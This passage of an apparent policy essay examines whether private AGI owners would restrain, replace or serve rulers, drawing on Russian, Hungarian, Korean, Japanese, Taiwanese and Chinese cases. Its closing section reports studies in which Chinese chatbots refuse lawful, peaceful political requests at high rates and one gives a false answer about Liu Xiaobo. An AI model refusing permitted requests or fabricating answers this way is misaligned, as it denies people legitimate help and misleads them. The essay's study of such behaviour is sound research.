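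Criminal cases are also advancing, though some of the most dramatic concern politicians rather than owners. Pester Lloyd's *Das Geld lag im Wald* (2026) reports that investigators found more than 6 billion forints in cash, some of it buried in forests, in the case of the former minister Miklós Seszták. In early December prosecutors reopened a fraud case they had closed in 2018, which concerns the company Elios and involves Orbán's son-in-law (Pester Lloyd, *Elios-Ermittlungen wieder aufgenommen*, 2026). Investigators are also pursuing Orbán's brother (Euronews, *'Nobody is immune' warns Hungary's asset recovery boss*, 2026).

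The government has had the most trouble with companies in which public money is invested through funds. A fund's manager, not its investors, normally decides how to use its shares, so the state can supply most of the money without controlling the company. On 3 November parliament passed a law letting investors with 60% of a closed-end fund replace its manager. President András Baka sent it to the Constitutional Court, which struck down parts of it on 3 December. Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary’s Constitutional Court Rules Against Capital Markets Amendments* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the rule for funds where the state holds a majority, but saw no good reason to give private majority investors the same power over small investors. They also objected that managers would get too little time to prepare and no compensation for some of their costs.

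Parliament can pass a narrower version. For now the ruling may disrupt the government's plans for its stakes in MBH Bank and in 4iG, a telecommunications and defence technology group, according to Portfolio.hu's *Elkaszálta a Tisza törvénymódosítását az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026). The Russian state took Yukos's main oil fields 14 months after arresting the company's owner, and no judge stopped it. Hungary's slower process is better for the rule of law, and it protects small investors as well as Orbán's friends. But if one of those friends owned an AGI, the same safeguards would leave him in control of it while the government redrafted its law.

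### Whether a private AGI would restrain, replace or serve the ruler

If the owners are stronger than the ruler, as in Russia in 1996, several of them with similar AI systems might restrain him, though mainly for their own benefit and only while they stayed roughly equal. If one became much stronger than the others, he could choose the next president or govern without one, so a private AGI is most likely to replace the ruler where owners are already stronger than he is. No Russian banker gained that much control. The bankers' power came from money and television, while the state still controlled the police and prosecutors, and Putin turned those against them within a few years. An owner whose AGI brought him only money would be just as vulnerable to the state.

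If a ruler is stronger than the owners, a private AGI would serve him. Putin has let Yandex's managers run the technology, which may give them some influence over what is technically possible, but they have little influence over how the state uses it. An owner who used an AGI to support the opposition would repeat Khodorkovsky's mistake with an asset that threatens the ruler far more.

Owners whom the ruler made rich would probably serve him most willingly, since they owe him their fortunes and saw what happened to Simicska. Before an election, such an owner could give the ruling party an AGI to run its campaign and watch its opponents. After a defeat, he could keep the system and use it to help the party return. His AGI would then restrain the newly elected ruler instead of the one who made him rich. Unger has the same worry about ordinary money and cites Peru, where a president's stolen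 fortune outlasted his fall and another member of his family is now president.

All of this assumes that controlling an AGI would resemble controlling an oil company or a television channel. Neither Russia nor Hungary has a leading AI lab, so their histories can't test that assumption. Rosneft could keep pumping Yukos's oil because the fields stayed where they were and the workers had no reason to leave, but a ruler who seizes an AI lab today may lose the engineers who make it valuable. That risk gives the lab's owner some protection that Khodorkovsky lacked. An AGI that could maintain and improve itself would remove this protection, because the ruler would no longer need the engineers.

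## Case histories: South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

In Russia and Hungary, business owners close to the government mostly ended up serving it. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also have close ties between officials and large companies. But all three are liberal democracies, and their companies have sometimes turned the government down without being ruined.

### The developmental state

A developmental state steers industry with credit, contracts and targets but leaves it privately owned. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the term famous in 1982 with a book about Japan, whose trade ministry guided manufacturers after the Second World War.

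General Park Chung-hee built a harsher version in South Korea after he seized power in 1961. He arrested leading businessmen for illicit profits and released them once they agreed to build the factories he wanted. He also nationalised the commercial banks, so officials decided who could borrow. In the late 1960s exporters paid about 6% interest, while ordinary bank loans cost around 25%. Officials set export targets, Park reviewed progress at monthly meetings, and a company that kept missing its targets could lose its cheap loans. Exports were a good test because a company could not bribe its customers in America as it could an official.

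The sociologist Peter Evans explained in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) why this worked better than most state direction of industry. Officials were "embedded", meaning close enough to companies to know what they could do and set realistic targets. They were also autonomous enough to refuse companies' demands and punish those that wasted public money, partly because ministries recruited through hard exams and promoted on merit. Evans's theory explains how officials can discipline companies, but someone also has to discipline the officials, and nobody could do that under Park.

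### The same partnership under two regimes

South Korea became a democracy in 1987. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and first elected its president directly in 1996. Both countries kept state banks, industrial planners and many of the same large companies, which allows a rare comparison of the same partnership between state and business before and after democracy.

In 1985 the government of the military ruler Chun Doo-hwan broke up Kukje, one of South Korea's ten largest business groups, by having banks cut off its credit. Kukje's owner had reportedly given too little to causes that Chun favoured. In 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled the break-up unconstitutional. The owner never got his group back, but companies now had a court that would hear such a complaint.

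Alongside the shift to democracy, companies had grown richer and could borrow abroad, so they needed officials less. Japan's experience suggests that companies' dependence on officials matters too. Japan was already a democracy in 1965, when Sumitomo Metal refused the trade ministry's request to cut steel production. The ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in. Officials could put the same pressure on an AI lab that depended on them for chips.

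### South Korea's contest for a national AI model

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies can adapt. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The five chosen teams would share 200 billion won (about $150 million) in support, including data and computing chips, as The Korea Times (2025) reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*.

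| Date | Teams left | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 5 | Ministry picks LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage |
| January 2026 | 3 | Naver Cloud and NC AI go out |
| February 2026 | 4 | Motif Technologies, a start-up, joins |
| August 2026 | 3 | Motif goes out |
| February 2027 (planned) | 2 | Ministry picks the finalists |

Naver's score was high enough to continue. But the ministry ruled that its system was not independent because Naver had used part of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba without retraining it, The Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry then invited new applicants to fill a vacancy. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, which had not made the original five, all said they were not considering applying. Many companies thought their engineers would do better working on their own technology, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team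 Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026).

The Korea Times (2026) reported that the ministry still chose a group led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model in September 2026, after Naver had turned the ministry down, and offered the group up to 256 advanced Nvidia chips. But declining a subsidy is much easier than refusing an order, and no Korean lab is known to have faced a demand like the one the Pentagon made of Anthropic. The ministry's main penalty in the contest is to stop supplying chips, which hurts a start-up more than it hurts Naver.

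The second cut, which eliminated Motif, was more controversial. Motif's model scored 47 on an independent index of AI performance, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31 (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and 4 points separated the best and worst teams on them. Expert judges awarded up to 35 points and users up to 25. The ministry said Motif was weaker on practical use (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

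LG came last on the outside index and first with the expert judges, Edaily reported. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used to run LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* reported that he faced questions about this conflict of interest when he was nominated in 2025. Nobody has shown that he influenced the scores, and Naver's loss is some evidence against simple favouritism, because the president had also hired Naver's head of AI as a senior aide (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). Motif filed a formal objection and asked for its detailed scores. The ministry replied that all four teams had agreed to the criteria. The same three teams were still in the contest in October.

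### From lending chips to owning shares

By autumn 2026 the ministry had decided that the contest wouldn't produce a frontier model. It announced a separate project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and the rest for training data. Companies must put in matching money, and the two contest finalists can choose whether to join, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The vice-minister in charge said that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and aimed instead to come close to China's best models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

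The government will take shares in return for the money, so that the public can share any profits. This could also give officials a vote on how a powerful model is used. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies. If votes were proportional to investment, the state would hold about 31% of them, which could make it the largest shareholder, though without a majority. The ministry has not decided the project's legal form.

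Park Jeong-ha warned that such a company could become a monopoly for a favoured few, and that the government might pressure businesses to provide the 11 trillion. Bae answered that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the two contest finalists, but switched to an open call and to buying shares because giving more than 10,000 chips to selected companies could look like favouritism. He also admitted that officials had kept no minutes of some planning meetings (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The ministry thus changed how it will choose the companies because it feared scrutiny, but lawmakers still don't know who would control the finished model.

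South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with 9.4 trillion won for AI. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) reports that about half of that, 4.6 trillion won, is for the top-tier model. The frontier project should start in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes academics who doubt that the country needs both programmes.

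### Japan's dormant votes in Rapidus

Japan spreads its support for AI models more widely. Since 2024 GENIAC, a programme of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), has helped dozens of developers pay for computing power. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported government plans to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years, largely on a new company involving SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks. Developers can decline such subsidies if they dislike the terms.

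The government has much stronger rights in Rapidus, a private company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Japan. In February 2026 the state invested 100 billion yen and 32 companies invested 167.6 billion, which made the state the largest shareholder. Its share of the votes is limited to 11.5% in normal times but rises to 40% if the company gets into trouble, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). A further 150 billion yen in June raised the emergency share to 60%, The Nation reported. The state also has a golden share, which lets it veto key decisions such as the appointment of directors.

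Under METI's *指摘事項等*, a statement of recommended terms, an emergency exists only if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, its chief executive can't work for a long time, or the company has committed a serious offence such as fraud or lying to the government. Even then, officials must first consult the company and conclude that it can't fix the problem. The normal cap is the largest private shareholder's percentage plus one point. The ministry's advisers explained in *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）* that they wanted managers to decide quickly and didn't want politics to scare off customers and investors.

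A similar arrangement might suit an AGI lab better than either permanent state command or no state role. Its managers would run the lab, and the state's votes would take effect only in an emergency, such as the managers hiding a dangerous test result. The weak point is that someone must declare the emergency, and in a declining democracy a president could invent one. A court or parliament would therefore need to confirm it.

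The 11.5% understates how much Rapidus depends on the state. METI's funding plan includes about 2.6 trillion yen of research money through the 2027 financial year, roughly ten times what the state had invested in shares by June. Japan's parliament debates the necessary budgets every year and so has regular chances to stop the project, but Rapidus can hardly defy the ministry that requests its funding each year. In October the ministry planned to buy another 400 billion yen of shares over three years, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

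### Taiwan and TSMC

The Taiwanese government's best-known partnership with industry is TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The state put up about 48% of the company's capital in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips put up 27.5%. Officials pressed reluctant Taiwanese businessmen to provide the rest, at a time when refusing the government was risky. The state's National Development Fund now owns about 6.4% of TSMC and has one of ten board seats, while foreign investors own more than 70%.

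The fund can't give TSMC orders, because the other shareholders and directors can outvote it. The government's power over the company comes mainly from laws on investment and technology exports, which let it refuse permission for large factories abroad. In late 2025, officials said the technology TSMC uses overseas should stay two generations behind what it uses at home. TSMC can otherwise choose its customers, prices and products.

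A company that is largely independent of its own government can still depend on a foreign one. The United States has sometimes constrained TSMC more than Taiwan's government has. In 2020 TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, then one of its largest customers, because of American export rules. In March 2025 its chief executive stood beside President Trump and promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona.

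Of the companies in these three countries, TSMC is the most like a private AGI developer, since it leads the world in a technology that other countries need. Taiwan's government has not tried to nationalise it. But TSMC can't use its chips to watch politicians or command soldiers, so it doesn't threaten Taiwan's leaders in the way the owner of an AGI might.

### When officials and companies collude

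Critics say close partnerships breed corruption, and there is plenty of evidence for this in South Korea. The political scientist David Kang argued in *Crony Capitalism* (2002) that bribery was widespread there even during years of fast growth. He thought it did limited damage because the government and the big companies were "mutual hostages", each able to hurt the other. An AGI could end that balance by making one side much less dependent on the other.

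In 2015 South Korea's state pension fund voted for a merger that strengthened Lee Jae-yong's control of Samsung. Courts later found that Lee had bribed President Park Geun-hye for help in securing that control. After huge protests, parliament impeached Park, and the Constitutional Court removed her in 2017. Park and Lee Jae-yong both went to prison. So did former president Lee Myung-bak, who had also taken bribes from Samsung. In 2010 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld former president Chen Shui-bian's conviction for taking bribes over the state's purchase of land for a science park.

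These prosecutions show that presidents and business heads can be punished, but the punishments were mild. Lee Jae-yong spent about a year and a half in prison, and he and both Korean presidents later received pardons. The courts also acted years after the bribes, which would be too late to stop someone from using an AGI to take power.

Collusion can also cause accidents. In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima nuclear disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the power company TEPCO. The ministry that promoted nuclear power had also housed the nuclear safety regulator. South Korea's science ministry similarly both funds the national AI models and administers the country's AI law. Officials who have committed trillions of won to a model may be slow to call it unsafe.

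### Six hours of martial law

The most serious recent test of South Korea's institutions came on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m., banned political activity and sent troops to parliament. Staff barricaded the doors, and lawmakers climbed fences to get in. Shortly after 1 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later. Parliament impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

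Parliament won partly because some soldiers and intelligence officials did not cooperate. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. His troops did not do so. Hong Jang-won, a senior intelligence official, testified that a general had asked him to help locate politicians for arrest and that he had not helped.

A government with its own AGI might not have needed Hong. If the system had access to phone and camera data, it could have found the lawmakers within minutes, and police could have stopped them before they reached the building. If a company had controlled the AGI, its managers could have refused to run the search. But they would have had to decide that night, before any court could rule, while depending on the government for chips and capital. A safeguard would have to be in place beforehand, such as a rule that the company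 ignores martial-law orders until parliament has voted.

### How far the lessons travel

All three countries rely on the United States for protection. A South Korean president who abolished democracy would risk the alliance that keeps about 28,500 American troops in the country. A country that leads in AGI may not depend on a protector in this way. But fear of losing American protection can't be the main reason the checks worked, because the United States also protected South Korea and Taiwan when they were dictatorships.

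The three governments are also trying to catch up. South Korea can compare its models with American and Chinese ones and see that the contest is falling short, much as Park Chung-hee could judge companies by their exports. The leading country has no better foreign models to compare with, so its officials and its leading lab could more easily agree that all was well. They would also have much more to gain from controlling the lab's model, whereas no Korean president has had a reason to seize LG's.

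The evidence is most applicable elsewhere on legal checks, but US law differs from South Korea's. South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution except for insurrection, so police could arrest Yoon while he was still in office. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity for official acts, even after they leave office. An American president who misused a state-held AGI through official orders would therefore have less reason to fear prison than Yoon did.

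## Case histories: AI founders and companies leaving China and Russia

A South Korean company can refuse its government and stay in the country, but a Chinese or Russian company has no court that would protect it afterwards, so its best way to refuse may be to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could go elsewhere. If so, a company that can't leave is weaker in every other dispute with its government. Founders also move to get chips, customers and investors, so not every departure is a refusal.

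### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks such as research or coding on its own. Xiao Hong founded the start-up Butterfly Effect in 2022, and it released Manus in March 2025 from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company had no frontier model of its own and built on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it mattered less to China's AI ambitions than DeepSeek did.

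Manus probably first wanted to leave China because of US restrictions. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury was reportedly examining the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark's investment in Manus (Gordon, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). A Singaporean company could also buy Nvidia's chips more easily. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025 and laid off staff in China as part of the move (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

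Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion, four times its value that spring. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would check the deal against laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. Chinese lawyers told Caixin that moving the company's code to Singapore might have broken export rules.

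In March, officials summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw. It gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By then Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team and its investors had reportedly been paid.

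Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but it gave Manus up. China could not easily enforce its order in Singapore or California, but the founders were within its reach. It could also have hurt Meta's advertising business, which earned about $18 billion from Chinese customers in 2024, or 11% of the company's revenue.

In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Early investors, including Tencent, planned a buyback at Meta's price, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). On 11 August, Manus announced the separation. It told some users it would delete whatever they had created since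 Meta took over.

Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore (RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026)). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the founders were running Manus independently again by early September. Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, though without a controlling stake.

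This was much milder than what happened to Khodorkovsky. The founders kept their jobs, and officials reportedly told Manus that they would leave its operations alone once it had separated from Meta. Gordon suggests that Beijing acted partly because Manus had so openly used Singapore to shed its Chinese identity. Officials seem to have objected more to the American buyer than to the move, since they appeared willing to let Xiao return to Singapore. But the state reversed a sale between two foreign companies without owning a share in either. Manus didn't have a frontier model, so a founder trying to move an AGI abroad should expect far worse treatment.

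### Passports and travel approvals

Beijing could stop Xiao and Ji because they were in China. Officials have also made it harder for researchers who have never moved abroad to leave. In March 2025, insiders reported that DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear whether the company or the state required this. Officials in DeepSeek's home province were also screening investors before they could meet its managers.

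The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might leak secrets, that American companies might acquire Chinese technology, or that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. This makes state involvement at DeepSeek more likely but doesn't prove it, because a company might collect passports on its own initiative to stop competitors from poaching its engineers.

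By May 2026 the practice had spread to other private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, describes employers asking top researchers for their passports because their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some employers presented this as company policy and others as government guidance, so an engineer who wants to travel has no official order to appeal against.

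The government then wrote part of this into law. Under State Council rules in force since 15 September, officials can stop citizens who break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials could easily stretch such terms (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

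Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips abroad. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) stresses that this is not a total ban, but sources expected the list of people covered to grow. An executive who gets permission to attend a conference in Paris while his family stays in China could still defect, but he would have to leave them behind.

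### Export controls on models

A departing company needs to take its models as well as its people. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry was consulting companies about how to limit the transfer of advanced technology abroad (Trivium China, *China is still mulling model controls*, 2026). Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

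The draft that followed on 16 October was less strict. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export "restricted" technologies and could not export "prohibited" ones. The table combines accounts from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

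| What a company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Exempt |
| Share technology that is already public | Exempt |
| Publish a new model openly | Simplified or automatic licence |
| Export a model with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities | Restricted |
| Export core technology of a model trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited |
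| Export an agent designed for defence or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |

Companies had to start registering certain technology transfers the same day, although the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed their registration within a week. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced the registrations and called them proof that companies could keep expanding abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). One start-up founder told the same outlet that clear rules were an improvement, because small companies had previously had to guess what officials would accept.

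The draft export controls would do little to stop Chinese labs from selling abroad, but they would make it harder for labs to relocate. When a foreign customer uses DeepSeek's website, the questions go to the company's computers, and the weights can stay in China. A lab that relocated would have to take its weights and training methods with it, which the draft restricts. A lawyer cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) adds that registration could also affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. A company like Manus might therefore have to notify Beijing before signing a sale.

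Open publication leaves an important gap in controls on what departing engineers can take with them. If DeepSeek publishes a model, its engineers can leave China without any files and download it in Singapore, though they would still lack unpublished training data and code. Registration lets officials learn about a release while they can still stop it.

The commerce ministry also gives safety reasons, such as preventing AI from writing malicious software by itself and keeping AI under human control. These are reasonable aims. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. That request limited who could use the models, but China also restricts where AI developers can go.

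### What got out of Russia

Russia allowed part of Yandex, its largest technology company, to leave. Nebius, Yandex's Dutch parent, sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept a cloud-computing business, a data-labelling company, a self-driving car developer, an online school and a data centre in Finland, with about 1,300 employees. The businesses it sold had brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue and included the search engine, the taxi service, the Russian users' data and the Yandex name.

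In September 2025 Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, worth more than three times what the Russian business had sold for. Russian officials approved the split because the state kept what it cared about most, a search engine and data on millions of citizens.

A founder who is safe abroad may still have to keep quiet until the company has also left. Volozh, Yandex's founder, had lived in Israel since 2014, but he didn't publicly condemn the invasion of Ukraine until August 2023, a year and a half after it began. While Yandex had thousands of employees in Russia, anything he said could have put them at risk.

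In 2006 Pavel Durov started VKontakte, the social network that VK now runs. In 2011 he refused the security service's request to close opposition groups, and he later refused to hand over data on organisers of protests in Ukraine. Meanwhile, investors friendly to the Kremlin bought out his co-founders. Durov sold his 12% stake in January 2014, lost his job as chief executive that April and left the country. The network, its users and their messages stayed behind, and the managers who succeeded him cooperated with the state.

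Pavel Durov launched the messaging app Telegram with his brother Nikolai in 2013 and ran it from abroad. In 2018 Telegram refused to give Russia's security service its encryption keys. Regulators tried to block the app, cutting off millions of Amazon and Google internet addresses, but most Russians could still reach it. The government gave up in 2020. VKontakte, the social network Durov had founded earlier, could not have held out for two years, because its offices were in Russia and police could have entered them.

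Leaving Russia didn't make Telegram wholly independent. During Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, Telegram blocked a service that Alexei Navalny's team used to recommend candidates. Durov cited a Russian ban on campaigning during the vote. Russia's 2025 restrictions on calls also covered Telegram. Other governments could also act against Durov, and French police arrested him in August 2024 over crimes committed by Telegram's users.

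| Company | What got out | What stayed behind | The ruler's remaining hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Founders, product and headquarters | Laid-off staff | Founders who could be summoned home |
| Nebius | A small part of Yandex and its founder | Search engine, taxis, user data and name | Little after the sale |
| Telegram | Founder, his brother and a new app | VKontakte and its users | Access to Russian users |

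Telegram succeeded partly because a small team could build it from scratch. A frontier lab needs far more money and computing power, but it can rent the computers, and its most valuable product, the trained model, is a file that can be copied and taken abroad. A state therefore has a much stronger reason to stop an AI founder from leaving than Russia had to stop Durov, who couldn't take VKontakte and its users with him.

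### Departures nobody reports

These cases are famous because governments fought over them. Journalists don't usually report on an engineer who takes a job in London and doesn't come back, or a founder who drops a plan to move after a call from an official.

Suppose 100 founders want to leave China. Sixty give up without trying, 36 leave quietly, and officials publicly stop the other four. Newspaper readers would see only the four failures, even though 90% of the founders who tried to leave succeeded. They also would not see the 60 who never tried, or know that only 36% of those who wanted to leave did. Public cases can therefore overstate how hard it is to leave for founders who try, and understate how much the barriers to leaving hold back the rest.

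### Whether leaving restrains a ruler

Losing talent may discourage an autocracy from mistreating the people who remain, but a ruler can offer them benefits without letting them refuse the state's demands. In 2022 Russia's digital minister estimated that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left and not come back. The government offered those who stayed cheaper mortgages and deferrals from military service, and gave their employers tax breaks. It didn't give technology companies any more freedom to refuse its demands.

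The opposite view is that departures remove the people most likely to resist and prompt the ruler to tighten control. VKontakte fits this view well, since its most stubborn executive left and it later became a tool of the state. Events after the Manus sale also fit. Bloomberg reported that the sale had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent, and The Next Web describes Chinese start-ups considering moving their legal headquarters back to the mainland. But Manus can't be the whole explanation for the tighter controls, because DeepSeek's staff were handing in their passports months before Manus moved to Singapore.

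The second view is more convincing for China so far. The government has mostly responded to the risk of departures by blocking them, which it can do because the country still has large domestic companies, investors and customers for those who stay. A threat to leave works best while the ruler wants foreign money and can't easily replace the staff, as with Yandex before the war. People who have left can no longer bargain on behalf of those who stayed.

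Departures also affect which country gets AGI first. If enough researchers leave China, its labs may slow down and labs elsewhere may speed up, though the researchers who stay may have less freedom. People who mainly fear a Chinese AGI might accept that trade-off, but a dissident in China might not.

Leaving would also become a weaker check once an AGI could replace the researchers, and before then a ruler would have a strong reason to stop anyone who might carry the weights abroad. Researchers therefore have the best chance of leaving early in their careers, before officials consider them important. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to start their companies abroad for the same reason. They would also need foreign governments to give visas to young researchers who are not yet famous and to let investors fund them.

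## Experiments, audits and archives on whether private firms restrain autocrats

Most AI companies in an autocracy never leave. If the ones that stay have no independence, nationalising them changes little for the ruler or the public. If they have some, keeping AGI in private hands might make even a dictatorship slightly safer. But to restrain a ruler, a company needs more than the freedom to set prices and choose products. It must be able to withhold something he wants, or have rivals that prevent any one faction from controlling all the best systems.

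### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence concerns companies that sell facial recognition to the Chinese police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats with nearly three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 companies.

Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, might cause both, so they also looked only at unrest that they could predict from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm affects whether people gather in the prefecture,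 but it shouldn't otherwise change what the police buy. The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no clear effect, so richer or better-run local government probably isn't the explanation. The evidence for this reduction is weaker than the result on purchases, because the police chose where to buy and two of the four versions of the estimate miss the usual 5% significance level.

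Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small, early case of a ruler needing fewer people to enforce his orders.

The suppliers gained too. After winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company registered about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues attribute the gains partly to police data, which a company can reuse in other products. They acknowledge that most of these products were minor inventions and that they can't completely rule out that the police picked companies that were already about to grow.

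Only 14% of the companies ever won a police contract, so a facial-recognition company could survive without one. But the police found 1,095 willing suppliers, and the data don't show whether any company turned them down on principle. The main results also don't separate private companies from partly state-owned ones such as Hikvision, so they can't show whether private owners were more reluctant.

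Beraja and colleagues suggest that this trade might protect companies, because a ruler who keeps needing new AI has a reason not to rob the people who invent it. That would ease the commitment problem. The protection would last only until an AGI could do the inventing.

*AI-tocracy* may also overstate how useful surveillance is to rulers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that when people are afraid, AI systems are trained on evasive and censored behaviour, and that false alarms lead to innocent people being punished. This is a good reason to doubt that rulers can use AI to learn what their people think. It matters less for breaking up protests, because a camera can identify people regardless of what they believe.

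### What Chinese models refuse

Chatbots offer a more direct test, because the Chinese government tells companies what to prevent but leaves them to work out how. Rules from August 2023 forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five non-Chinese models, 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, human rights cases and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

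Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models' extra refusals mainly concern sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also had academic origins. Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that the rules caused the censorship, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

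Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between requests. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

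| Where the request was set | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

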